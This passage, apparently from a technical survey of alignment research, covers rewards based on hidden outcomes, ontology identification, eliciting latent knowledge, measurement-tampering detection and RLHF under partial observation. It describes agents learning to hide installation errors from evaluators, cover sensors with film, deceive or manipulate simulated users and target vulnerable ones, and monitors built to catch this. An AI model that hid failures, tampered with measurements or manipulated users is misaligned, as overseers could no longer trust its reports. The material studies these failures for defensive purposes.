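The simulated agents above know the general form of the problem, but Wang also trained neural networks that had to discover it. In the proposed method, the network verifies 10% of training episodes and buys a full set of audits in 25%. It learns to predict the audited events from its observations so far, which trains its memory to keep the relevant cues. The strongest competing method used the same kind of network and the same corrected reward, but spent the audit budget on more verifications.

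In four tasks that required remembering two or three cues, the method with audits had a regret between 0.00 and 0.07. Every competing method that learned from outcomes had a regret between 0.25 and 0.32, the same level as an agent with no memory. This was true even of a network that verified every outcome and used five to six times the resources. Training the main competing method for four times as long didn't help, and the method with audits did better in all ten worlds of each task. When the cues appeared as text and a small language model made the decisions, audits reduced regret by about 0.2 with two or three events.

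The results were mixed in a grid world where the agent also had to find the cues. An agent can learn what to remember from an audit of a hidden event, but not where to go. The method with audits solved five of the ten worlds in each of two versions. Its competitor solved two in one version and six in the other, and the differences could be due to chance. When Wang gave both agents the same total budget in the second version, the competitor did better on average.

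#### Occasional checks on a misleading proxy

The arithmetic experiment described earlier tested verification alone. Randomly checking 5% of answers and applying a weighted correction raised a language model's final accuracy from 0.32 to 0.98. Each problem came with a suggested answer from an imaginary classmate, which was right 30% of the time. Half of the proxy reward was for giving that answer, and the model trained on the proxy alone ended up copying it in 99.7% of cases. Checking 5% of answers took about 1,300 checks, compared with 25,600 for checking every answer.

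The weighting matters as much as the checks. When Wang used the true outcome for the checked 5% of cases and the proxy for the rest, accuracy again ended at 0.32, because copying still earned a high reward in the other 95%. Penalising the model more heavily for departing from its original behaviour slowed the decline, and accuracy ended at 0.80.

The figure of 1,300 leaves out the 4,096 checked answers that Wang used to build the proxy. A model that ignored the proxy and learned only from the checked 5% reached 0.975, so a useful proxy mostly made training faster. Conditions for checking were ideal in this experiment, because a program could tell exactly whether an answer was right and the answers to check were chosen at random with a known probability.

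### Comparing the three approaches

Kosoy, Kazemipour and colleagues, and Wang all separate what an agent values from what it sees, but they make different demands on the evidence.

| Approach | Evidence about the outcome | If nothing can reveal the outcome | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental rewards (Kosoy) | Any experiment that is sure to end, even a disruptive one | The reward can't depend on it | For the limit on regret: visible states, no irreversible mistakes, experiments with a limited average duration |
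| Monitored decision process (Kazemipour and colleagues) | A monitor that shows the true reward or nothing | The agent assumes the lowest possible reward | Visible states, few enough to count; a known lowest reward |
| Audits and verification (Wang) | Hidden facts and final outcomes, each at a price | The agent can't guarantee a good result | Repeated episodes that start afresh; checks that are exact or have a known error rate |

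In the two-chemical example, if a laboratory can test the treated water, all three approaches lead the controller to use the test, but in different ways. Kosoy's agent would treat the test as its reward experiment, even if the test used up the water. Kazemipour and colleagues' agent would seek out tests until it had seen the result of each chemical. Wang's agent would weigh the test's price and would need only one exact test.

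If no test is possible, Kosoy's definition gives both chemicals the same value. The minimax rule gives both the lowest value, so the controller still has no basis for choosing between them, though it would prefer any third option known to give a better result. Wang's agent would have to report that its regret could be as high as one half.

A controller can do better if one of the bottles has a trustworthy label. If it is 90% confident in the label, it can use that chemical and expect 0.9 per round without ever seeing a result. None of the three guarantees covers this case, because each has to hold even if the label is wrong.

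## How can a utility function refer to hidden things in a world model the agent has learned?

Until now, the designer of the water gate has written the controller's model with "clean" and "contaminated" as variables, and so could assign them utilities of +10 and −100 directly. A controller that learns a model from years of river data will have its own variables. One might track sediment, another the time since heavy rain, and a third a blend of temperature and flow that hydrologists have no name for. The model might predict the lamp very well without containing anything that corresponds to clean water, and the designer would then have nothing to assign the utilities to.

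### Matching a description to the model

Hibbard proposes writing the utility function in terms of a specification, a description that an algorithm matches to a structure in the agent's model after the agent has learned the model. A short phrase was enough for his three-variable example, but for the real world he imagines specifications made of text, images, sounds or tables of numbers. A designer might identify a person by name, address and photographs, for example. He thinks people do something similar, learning a model of the world and then attaching their motives to parts of it, such as their mothers.

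Specifying a utility function requires assuming something about the environment. In chess, the designer knows the whole environment in advance and can write the function directly. In a completely unknown environment, the designer cannot specify one. Hibbard argues that other designs would do no better there, because a reward signal that accurately guides the agent already contains a good deal of knowledge. The physical world lies between these cases, since the designer knows some of it in advance but not all.

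Sometimes nothing in the model will fit the specification. The agent then fails, or keeps learning in case a match turns up. Sometimes several things fit, as when "clean" could mean free of bacteria or free of sediment. An agent that continues to learn may also find a better fit for the same words, and its behaviour will then change even though nobody has edited its utility function.

Suppose the controller matches "clean" to low sediment, which it can measure exactly. Sediment is low in all clean water and in half of contaminated water. The controller releases water 90% of the time and expects 9 points per decision, but the town gets 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −2 points because it also releases some contaminated water. A controller that treated low sediment as evidence of clean water could learn how often that evidence is wrong and allow for it. This controller would never find an error to allow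 for, because it takes "clean" to mean low sediment.

Hibbard assumes that a matching algorithm exists but doesn't describe one. He proves that the utility function stays computable if the algorithm always halts, even if it sometimes finds no match. He leaves the correctness of the matches to the skill of the designers.

### The pointers problem

Matching also assumes that the designer's concept refers to something. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* questions this. People value trees, cars and other people, which are hidden variables in their models of the world, and they care about the actual state of these things rather than their estimate of it. But a variable in someone's model may not correspond to anything real. Someone who values the happiness of ghosts wants the ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do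 for that person.

The AI could use either the person's model of the world or its own, and both can go wrong. Suppose a nineteenth-century council wants an AI to supply water free of miasma, the bad air that many physicians then blamed for disease. If the AI adopted the council's model, it would judge water by its smell and might release odourless water full of cholera. If it used a modern model, which doesn't include miasma, the council's utility function would have no input.

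Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds, some with a genocide taking place out of sight, and asks for a ranking. People mark a world down for the genocide only if a picture shows the graves, so the AI may learn that they prefer hidden genocides to visible ones. It could ask them to rank its actions instead, but they can't foresee all the consequences, and some actions may involve concepts their world models lack, as genetic engineering would have for premodern people. People's behaviour is no better as a guide. Their choices depend only on their estimates of the hidden variables, and the AI can't learn from them how much people value things those choices don't affect, such as the happiness of distant strangers.

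Some concepts do refer to things in the world. Wentworth points out that even an alien with a radically different model could notice that trees form a repeating pattern, because examining one tree gives information about others. But it is hard to say in general when a variable in one model corresponds to something in the world or in another model, and what it corresponds to.

Abram Demski, whose earlier posts gave the problem its name, replies that no general rule for finding correspondences would be enough, because the right way to handle a concept that refers to nothing real depends on the preferences of the person who holds it. If an AI believes the moon is made of blue cheese and the person doesn't trust that belief, they may find its plans unacceptable even if it has their utility function exactly right. Demski suggests that the AI should use the beliefs people would endorse on reflection,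 including their views on how to revise a mistaken concept. This leaves the council in charge of its own goals, but the AI now has to learn a standard for good belief as well as a utility function.

### Replacing the model

When an agent adopts a new model, it has to match its goals to that model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) addresses this problem. It defines an agent's ontology as its model of its environment, and an ontological crisis as a case where a new ontology leaves the old goal undefined. In de Blanc's example, an agent that uses classical physics has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model that doesn't include atoms, it can no longer evaluate its goal.

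De Blanc's method covers models with a finite number of hidden states. It looks for a map φ that gives each state of the new model a probability distribution over the states of the old one. The utility of a new state is then an average of old utilities:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(z given s) × U_old(z)

where the sum runs over the old states z.

The method chooses φ together with a second map in the opposite direction by testing how well each model can replace the other. It translates a state of the new model into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there, and translates the prediction back. The result should be close to the new model's own prediction. The same should hold when starting from the old model, and both models should predict similar sensor readings. The method adds up the mismatches, using a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, and searches for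 the pair of maps with the smallest total.

De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that there are five squares. The best map found by a simple search, repeated from ten random starting points, matches the new ends with the old ends, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It splits the new middle square almost evenly between the old second and third. The right end keeps its utility of 1 and every other square gets 0, as one would hope. If the agent had wanted to stand on the old second square, the new second square would be worth 1 and the middle square about 0.5.

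De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It is too slow for large models, and it doesn't cover continuous models, time steps of different lengths, or changes to the agent's sensors or motors. The search can also stop at a map that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

The method is also limited because it compares only the two models' predictions. Suppose the controller discovers that its old category "contaminated" covers two things, bacteria and harmless silt. The lamp shows green for 10% of each, and every load of water is independent of the last. A map that sends both to "contaminated" then reproduces all the old model's predictions exactly. Silt therefore inherits a utility of −100, although the town would gladly drink the water. The old model described how contaminated water behaved but not why it was bad, so comparing the two models' predictions cannot reveal the reason.

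### Teaching a goal in the environment

Training an agent by example avoids hand-written translations, but the examples have to identify the right thing. Arbital's article on environmental goals, with commentary by Eliezer Yudkowsky, turns its apricot example into a test problem. During training, the agent's actions are restricted, and it gets a reward exactly when there is an apricot on the plate. When the restriction ends, parts of the environment that were constant during training start to vary, and some offer easier ways to get the reward without an apricot. A solution would make the agent use its new freedom to produce apricots more effectively. The solution can't depend on a sensor that the agent can never fool, or on switching off learning.

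One approach in the article is to identify the apricot as a hidden cause of the agent's observations while the agent is still passive, and make that cause the goal. Another is to train the agent not to tamper. The designer expands the agent's range of actions several times, at first using an extra signal to mark each fake way of getting the reward. The designer then turns the signal off to see whether the agent has learned to avoid fakes in general. Yudkowsky thinks the second approach is easier to try but may teach too little, since the agent might learn to avoid only its own interference. If a stranger started pressing the reward button, he would have more confidence in an agent that had identified the apricot.

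Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), sketch a way to identify such a goal in a learned model. A person puts a sandwich in the room while the agent watches, and the designer records the state G that the agent's model assigns to the world at that moment. The agent then tries to bring about states similar to G. Since the full state has far too many dimensions to compare directly, it compares a short list of features f:

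U(S) = −‖f(S) − f(G)‖²

The utility is highest when the features of S match those of G. The method therefore depends on which features are chosen, and Taylor and colleagues suggest ones that help to predict future observations. Suppose the agent puts a photograph of a sandwich in front of the camera and a rock on the scale, and tricks the person into pressing the button for food. The current readings are the same as for a real sandwich, but later readings would differ if the agent moved the camera. Features that help to predict those later readings should therefore differ between the two states.

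A delusion box defeats this, because it can make every future reading match those of a room with a sandwich. Taylor and colleagues respond by considering the moment before the agent enters the box, when it could still turn back and see that there is no sandwich. The features of that moment should be far from those of G. If the features can change only slowly, those of the next state must be far from G's too. For example, if the distance is 10 and the features can move by at most 1 per step, they are still at least 9 away after the agent enters the box. Taylor and colleagues say the idea still needs a formal treatment. The limit on how fast the features change would also have to let the agent get from an empty room to a real sandwich, and an agent that deluded itself just as gradually might stay within that limit.

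Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* sorts approaches of this kind by what they learn from. The bridge-building agent that could fool its own camera uses supervised learning, in which a classifier judges observations. The designer can add fakes to the training examples, but can't anticipate every fake that a later, more capable agent will invent. Model-utility learning avoids this problem by having the classifier judge the state of the learned world model instead. It also offers a way to handle ontological crises, in which the agent retrains the classifier on the original examples when the model changes.

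However, people had to label those examples. The concept "a situation that people labelled as a bridge when they trained this system" fits the labels at least as well as "a bridge" does, and it fits better if people ever made a mistake. More negative examples can't exclude it, because that would require labelling the same example both positive and negative. A commenter says the result could be an agent that creates stimuli that would hack your brain if you were alive to see them.

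Demski's remaining category, human hypothesis evaluation, lets people evaluate the hypotheses directly. For instance, the agent could ask them to classify imaginary bridges in worlds where nobody labels anything. Those would still be bridges, so people's answers would distinguish the two hypotheses. But the agent would have to describe states of its learned model in terms people understand, which requires much of the translation that the method was meant to provide.

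### Utilities for propositions

Several theories are meant to avoid the need to translate a utility function into the learned model's terms by defining the function on a different input. Kosoy's instrumental rewards, for example, depend only on what an agent's experiments could reveal, so two models that predict the same results for every experiment give the same reward.

Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* rejects the assumption that utility belongs to complete descriptions of the physical world. On that assumption, a utility function for the gate would have to find the clean water among the particles, and a change in physics would make it obsolete. Demski prefers a framework named after Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which utility attaches to propositions that the agent can think about. "The water is clean" can have a utility even if the agent has no complete description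 of any world. The utilities only have to be consistent. If A and B can't both be true, then

U(A or B) = [P(A) × U(A) + P(B) × U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

Suppose the controller assigns −100 to "contaminated water reaches the town", then learns that 10% of contaminated water contains only silt and the rest contains bacteria. The original judgement still makes sense in the new model, which is an advantage over a function defined on the old model's states. If silt is as good as clean water, at +10, bacteria must be worth about −112 to keep the average at −100. The controller could instead keep −100 for bacteria and raise the utility of "contaminated" to −89. Both options satisfy the averaging rule, so the rule can't determine which one the town would want.

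Demski also argues that the standard view excludes some reasonable preferences. Suppose pressing a button at any time is worth 10, and never pressing it is worth −10. A program that calculates this utility from an infinite history would search for a press and never stop if there was none. An agent that works with propositions needs only a probability that it will ever press the button, and it can lower that probability each day it doesn't press it.

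Kosoy agrees that the problem of changing ontologies is real but finds this only a hint of a solution. A complete solution would have to specify the language of the propositions and how observations change their utilities, and include a proof of something useful about the resulting agent. Kosoy also gives a case where the probabilities are no easier to compute than the utility function. Someone picks a computer program at random, and the button is pressed if and when the program halts. The chance of a press on any particular day is computable, but the chance that one ever happens is Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute. Demski hopes that logical induction, a theory of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that one can't yet prove, will fill some of these gaps, but concedes that an agent built on it could put off pressing the button forever if each delay brought some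 benefit.

### Utilities for computations

Kosoy and Appel propose a more radical answer in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. Each hypothesis describes physics in its own variables, and utility depends on which computations the physical world carries out. An agent that wants diamonds would care about computations that simulate the physics in which its designer defined "diamond". If it later adopts a deeper physics, it checks whether the new physics still carries out those computations, so it doesn't have to find diamonds among the new particles.

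A simpler design would add to each hypothesis a map from its physics to the things the agent values. Kosoy and Appel object that these maps make absurd hypotheses too easy to state, such as one in which a constant of physics doubles if all paperclips are red. An agent that favours simple hypotheses would give these too much weight.

The central tool of the theory, the bridge transform, infers from a hypothesis which programs the universe is running. In the simplest case there is one program, with output 0 or 1. If the physical world would look the same whatever the output, nothing in it depends on the program, so the program need not be running. If the world reveals the output exactly, the program must be running. Suppose a lamp would be green with probability 0.95 for an output of 1 and 0.10 for an output of 0. The two distributions overlap by 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15, and the probability that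 the program isn't running is at most 0.15. (The remainder, 0.85, is the Youden's index of the gate's lamp.)

The theory needs infra-Bayesianism, which represents beliefs as sets of probability distributions and judges an action by the worst distribution in the set. In the podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (AXRP, 2022), Kosoy explains that infra-Bayesianism is for agents that can't assume their environment is among the hypotheses they consider. With ordinary probabilities, the bridge transform would imply that more or less every program is always running.

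Kosoy and Appel prove several properties of the bridge transform for finite sets of states and programs. The most relevant is that replacing a coarse description of physics with a consistent finer one, such as atoms in place of everyday objects, can reveal more computations but never removes any the agent had already established. They also show how to define utilities over hidden states and over patterns in a simple simulated universe. They do not prove that such an agent would learn to act well. About a year later, in the comments on *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy reported no new problems with the framework but little progress on the open ones.

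The original theory also requires that a utility function never assign higher utility to a universe because it runs fewer computations, so no world can be worse than an empty one. In Kosoy's example, an agent cares only about two experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green room. Having neither must be the worst outcome and having both the best, even if the agent would like to treat one of the experiences as torture. People can easily imagine lives and worlds worse than nothing, and Kosoy called this conflict the strongest objection to the theory. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) gives new definitions that remove the requirement.

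### Variables that different models share

Wentworth's example of the trees suggests looking for concepts that any good model would contain. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, one agent can be sure that its hidden variable is a function of another's. The paper considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two pieces of data. Each has a hidden variable that mediates between the pieces, meaning that once you know the variable, learning one piece doesn't help you predict the other. Alice doesn't know what Bob's variable is.

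Her variable is guaranteed to be a function of his if and only if it is also redundant, meaning that either piece of data determines it. They call a variable with both properties a natural latent. Temperature is an example. Two separate regions of a gas in equilibrium have the same temperature, so you can learn it by measuring either one, and once you know it, the detailed motions in one region give you almost no information about those in the other.

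This follows because Bob's variable explains the whole connection between the two pieces of data, and so must contain any information they share. Alice can read her variable from either piece, so it is shared information, and Bob's variable must contain it. For the converse, Bob could use the first piece itself as his hidden variable, since it trivially explains the connection. Alice's variable is then a function of his only if the first piece determines it. The same argument applies to the second piece.

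The theorem also holds approximately. If Bob's variable mediates exactly, and each piece of data alone leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about Alice's variable, then Bob's variable leaves at most 2ε. In an example from the paper, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and does the same with another 1,000 flips. One batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other, so the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

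At the gate, let the two pieces of data be two sets of five lamp readings on the same water, with independent errors. Before any reading, the controller has 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the water's quality. One reading leaves 0.28 bits, and five leave 0.014. The water's quality is therefore close to a natural latent. Any other model that predicts the readings and explains why the two sets agree must leave at most 0.029 bits of uncertainty about it. A designer could safely expect a learned model to contain the water's quality in some form.

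The result guarantees that a translation exists but doesn't provide it. It also requires the agents to agree on how to divide the data, and many pairs of observations have no useful natural latent. Measuring error in bits also leaves out the stakes. A 0.2% chance of being wrong is only 0.021 bits, but it would lose 200 points on average if the error had a utility of −100,000. Finally, the theorem applies to whatever variable the lamp responds to. If the lamp responds the same way to silt and bacteria, any good model of its readings will contain "silt or bacteria", but the town cares only about the bacteria.

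### Asking a trained model what it knows

Nobody chooses the variables in a neural network, and the designer sees only millions or billions of numbers. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center proposed finding out about the hidden variables by asking the network questions, and they called the problem of doing this "eliciting latent knowledge". Their example was an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. Its internal state may reflect that a thief has replaced the diamond with a picture, even though the cameras show nothing wrong.

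Suppose a network has learned to predict the lamp at the gate, and its internal state registers whether someone has covered the lamp with green film. The designer trains a second program, a reporter, to read that state and answer "Is the water clean?" The training answers come from an inspector who looks at the lamp and sometimes tests the water. The reporter could learn to be a direct translator, which reports what the network's model implies about the water, or a human simulator, which reports what the inspector would believe.

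If the inspector is right in every training case, both reporters get a perfect score. If the film sometimes fools the inspector, the human simulator scores higher, because it reproduces the mistakes in the labels. Demski found the same flaw in model-utility learning, and here it applies directly to trained networks. Preferring the simpler reporter may not help either. The human simulator needs a model of the inspector, and that model's complexity is fixed, while a direct translator may become more complex as the network's concepts move further from human ones. Christiano and colleagues described a series of training strategies and a way each could fail, and left the general problem open.

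In 2023, Fabien Roger and colleagues published a benchmark for a narrower task, detecting measurement tampering. Its four text datasets include computer programs with tests and stories about events monitored by sensors. Each example comes with several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. The measurements are reliable in a trusted set of easier examples, but in the rest they may all be positive either because the outcome occurred or because something tampered with them. The detector has to tell these two cases apart without labels for them.

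Having several measurements makes the task easier than the general problem, because errors that don't come from tampering rarely coincide. Suppose the gate has three lamps, each of which independently shows green for 10% of contaminated loads. All three will be green by chance for only one contaminated load in 1,000. If tampering turns all three green for another 2% of contaminated loads, it accounts for about 95% of the contaminated water that passes all three lamps. A detector that recognises tampering would therefore catch nearly all of that water, even if it could detect nothing else about it. Failed tampering also leaves evidence, because the lamps disagree, and one method that Roger and colleagues tried learns from such cases.

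Their methods did better than simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best possible performance. The models they used were much weaker than those of 2026. All of the methods depend on the trusted set. They must learn from its easy examples how the network represents a real outcome, then recognise such outcomes in harder examples, where the network may represent them differently.

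## What if the people who judge the outcome also see only part of it?

So far, the designer of the water gate has written down the utility of each outcome. For many tasks nobody can do that, so developers learn utilities from people's judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), used for ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and many other models, people compare pairs of an agent's attempts at a task. A program infers from their choices how much they value each attempt, and developers train the agent to score well on that measure.

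Like the gate's controller, the judges often have to infer the outcome. Someone who rates a chatbot's answer usually hasn't seen the web pages the chatbot read, and someone who rates a programming assistant may see only a log of its work. The judges' mistakes about the outcome become part of the utility function.

### What the agent learns to maximise

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a human who sees only observations, such as a log, while the agent sees everything. From a log o, the human forms a belief B(s given o), which is a probability for each sequence of events s that might have produced it. If G(s) is the value the human would give those events if they knew about them, the log is worth

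Σ B(s given o) × G(s)

to the human. When two logs differ in value by d, the human prefers the better one with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−βd))

so they make more mistakes when the logs are close in value. A higher β means fewer mistakes. This rule is called Boltzmann rationality.

Standard RLHF assumes that the human saw everything, so it treats the value the human assigns to the log as the value of the events. If the same events always produce the same log, RLHF learns this assigned value up to a constant, given enough comparisons. The agent therefore learns to maximise how good its work looks to someone with the human's beliefs.

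If a town council rated each release from the gate by the colour of the lamp, it would recreate the fixed score for green described earlier, and a controller trained on its ratings would learn to use the green film. The council's beliefs would be right for an uncovered lamp but wrong once the controller covered it. Lang and colleagues note that if the human knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly, the average score would equal the true average.

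### A failed installation

In their main example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs them. Installing the drivers is worth 1 and installing CUDA is worth another 10. A failed attempt at CUDA is worth −5, and hiding the failure subtracts a further amount, which we set at 1. After installing the drivers, the agent can stop, try CUDA with normal logging, or try it with error messages suppressed.

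If the drivers appear in the log but CUDA doesn't, the human can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or stopped there. Suppose they consider the two possibilities equally likely.

| What the log shows about CUDA | What happened | True value | Value to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | CUDA works | 11 | 11 |
| An error | The attempt failed | −4 | −4 |
| Nothing | The agent stopped after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
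| Nothing | The attempt failed and the agent hid it | −5 | −2 |

The human is suspicious of the silent log but still prefers it to a visible error, 88% of the time if β is 1. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the agent's three options have these averages:

| Choice after the drivers | True average | Average as the human sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
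| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

The agent learns to hide errors, although the human would rather see them. It would stop only if the human thought a silent log was more than 5/6 (about 83%) likely to be hiding an error. At 5/6, a silent log looks as bad to the human as a visible error.

More suspicion can cause a different failure. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after the drivers, and the human is 90% sure that a silent log hides an error. Stopping is worth 1, but the human rates it at −4.4. Trying CUDA without hiding errors is worth −2.5, and the human rates it correctly, above both other options. The agent therefore makes an attempt that will probably fail, and gives up 3.5 points to show that it has nothing to hide. If the human were less suspicious, the agent would hide errors instead. Lang and colleagues show that no level of suspicion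 leads this agent to stop when the chance of success is above zero but below one third.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues give these two failures exact definitions. A policy's overestimation error is the average amount by which the human overrates its results, counting zero whenever they don't overrate them. Its underestimation error is the same for underrating. They compare the learned policy with the policy that is truly best:

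- Deceptive inflation means that the learned policy has a higher overestimation error and looks better to the human.
- Overjustification means that it has a lower underestimation error but is truly worse.

In the first installation example, the overestimation error rises from 0 to 1.5. In the second, the underestimation error falls from 5.4 to 0. "Deceptive" here describes the effect on the human's beliefs, so the definition doesn't require the agent to have any intent.

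Overjustification can be harmful even though the human ends up better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work in detail, leaving the adviser no time to discuss what to do next.

They prove that if standard RLHF prefers a policy that isn't truly the best, and doesn't also rate the best policy as highly, the learned policy must show at least one of the two failures. The proof starts from the fact that, for any policy,

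apparent value − true value = overestimation error − underestimation error

The learned policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best policy, so the left side is larger for the learned policy. The right side must then be larger too, so the learned policy must lead to more overestimation or less underestimation than the best policy.

An agent can also benefit from a human who is too trusting. In a second example, the task is to install Python and then NumPy, and the normal log records only failures. A human who sees nothing about NumPy in the log is 90% sure that it installed successfully. The agent therefore learns to skip NumPy, since it still gets credit for installing it. If the human is less than 30% sure, the agent instead learns to produce a long log that the human would rather not read. In simulations with learned rewards, the agent's behaviour changed where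 the formulas predicted in the CUDA example. The same was true in this example, with four exceptions.

### Recovering the true utility

A designer who knows what the human believes can interpret the feedback better. In the NumPy example, Python is worth 1 and NumPy another 5, so the trusting human values the silent log at 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5. Suppose the learner knows that the human is 90% sure of a quiet success, and has worked out from other logs that stopping after Python is worth 1. It can then solve

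0.9x + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5

and find that a quiet success is worth 6. It no longer gives the agent credit for work it skipped.

This fails in the CUDA example because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. If the human considers the two cases equally likely, the feedback shows only that their values average 11. Both could be worth 11, or a success without suppression could be worth 1 and a success with it 21. A learner that inferred the second pair of values would train the agent to suppress errors, even with a perfect model of the human's beliefs.

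In general, let D(s) be the difference between two candidate utility functions. Apart from a constant, which doesn't affect any choice, they produce the same feedback if

Σ B(s given o) × D(s) = 0 for every log o

Lang and colleagues define the ambiguity as the set of such differences that can arise from adding up rewards for individual states. The feedback determines the true utility, up to a constant, exactly when this set contains only zero. In that case, small errors in the designer's model of the human's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred utility. If the set contains other differences, a utility function that fits all the feedback can lead to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF.

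Lang and colleagues tested both kinds of learner in four versions of the installation examples. Standard RLHF never found the best policy, while the learner given the human's beliefs found it in three. In one of those three, the feedback was still ambiguous, and the researchers attribute that success to luck.

### Modelling beliefs about features

People don't assign a probability to every possible sequence of events on a computer, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes their beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a program is valid or has a security flaw. An outcome's utility is the sum of its features' strengths, each multiplied by how much the human values that feature. The human's feedback follows the same formula, but with the strengths the human believes are present.

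In one of their examples, an evaluator rates several blocks of code and misses a security flaw in one of them. If the evaluator notices no flaws in the other blocks, the feedback doesn't show how bad flaws are, and even fits a utility function that rewards them. Adding one block with a flaw that the evaluator does notice solves the problem. Suppose the evaluator gives plain valid code 1 point and valid code with an obvious flaw −9. The learner can then infer that a flaw is worth −10 and correct the score of the block with the missed flaw from 1 to −9, provided it knows that the flaw is there and that the evaluator didn't see it.

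The evaluator therefore doesn't have to detect every problem, but they do have to notice each kind of problem sometimes. More exactly, Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the true features of every possible outcome are a weighted sum of feature combinations that the human believes they have seen. (The weights can be negative.)

The designer doesn't need to know the human's exact features either. A broader model is enough if it can represent every combination of utilities and feedback that the true model allows and adds no ambiguity of its own. Lang and Forré suggest building one from a large neural network, whose internal state would supply the features. A second version of the network would imitate the evaluator's understanding. It might be prompted to think like a typical human evaluator or taken from an earlier stage of training. The designer would fit a utility function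 to the feedback using the second version's features, then apply it to the first version's features. This approach faces some of the same difficulties as eliciting a network's own knowledge. Lang and Forré call their way of imitating the evaluator speculative, and they did not test it.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that beliefs specified by hand don't transfer to open-ended tasks. Li, Liu and colleagues instead train a monitor to look for deception in the full record of what the agent did. A verifier checks the monitor's accusations, and the agent loses reward for those the verifier confirms. In their experiments with small language models, this reduced deception more than the alternatives they tried. The method avoids modelling the human's beliefs, but it needs a record that contains the evidence the human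 missed.

### Tests on trained models

The installation examples have only a few states, and their humans are simulated. Evidence from language models is broader, but it is less exact because researchers seldom know what the evaluators believed.

The best-known test with human evaluators is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), which compared people's judgements with correct answers before and after RLHF training. It reported that the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming tasks. Some of the programs were partly wrong but passed every test the evaluators wrote.

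These figures are now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs that they say made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. In a LessWrong post of the same title, they say they do not dispute the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

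Williams and Carroll (2024) found other evidence for that incentive in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, where models trained on feedback from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving well with everyone else, so checking a few random conversations would probably miss the problem. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that models also became more indifferent to the truth after RLHF.

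*RLHS* (2025) proposes collecting feedback later. A customer who rates a shopping assistant at the end of the conversation is rating their own prediction of how the purchase will turn out, and the assistant can raise the rating by misleading them. The proposed method simulates the customer's decision and its consequences before asking for a rating. This is less direct than obtaining verified outcomes, because it depends on the simulation being realistic.

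The listener's beliefs are also useful for measuring deception. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) compared five measures with people's judgements of how deceptive a dialogue was. The measure based on the listener's false beliefs agreed best, with a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.61 for counting false statements. An assistant can mislead someone without stating anything false, as in the silent log example.

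### When a helpful assistant hides information

In all these cases, training rewards the agent according to the human's opinion of the outcome. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) ask whether an assistant that wants exactly what the human wants would ever hide information. In an assistance game, the human and the assistant share one utility function, but only the human knows it, and the assistant has to learn it. In the games they study, each also sees only part of the world.

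An action interferes with observations if the assistant could have taken another action that had the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward but gave the human a more informative signal. In Blackwell's sense, one signal is more informative than another if adding noise to the first produces the second.

Sharing the human's goal removes the assistant's incentive to hide errors in a simple installation task. Suppose the installation works half the time, and the human must then decide whether to run an experiment worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the human doesn't run it and gets 0. With a log, the human runs it only after a success and averages 0.5, so the assistant turns logging on. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant knows nothing that the human doesn't, there is always a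 best pair of strategies in which the assistant never takes an interfering action.

They also find three reasons for a helpful assistant to interfere.

**The assistant knows something that it can't say.** The human asks for a list of CUDA versions and will install one of them. Only the assistant knows which versions are compatible with the other software. If it can only remove entries from the list, it should remove the incompatible ones. If only one of seven listed versions works, a human choosing at random would succeed one time in seven from the full list and every time from the shortened one.

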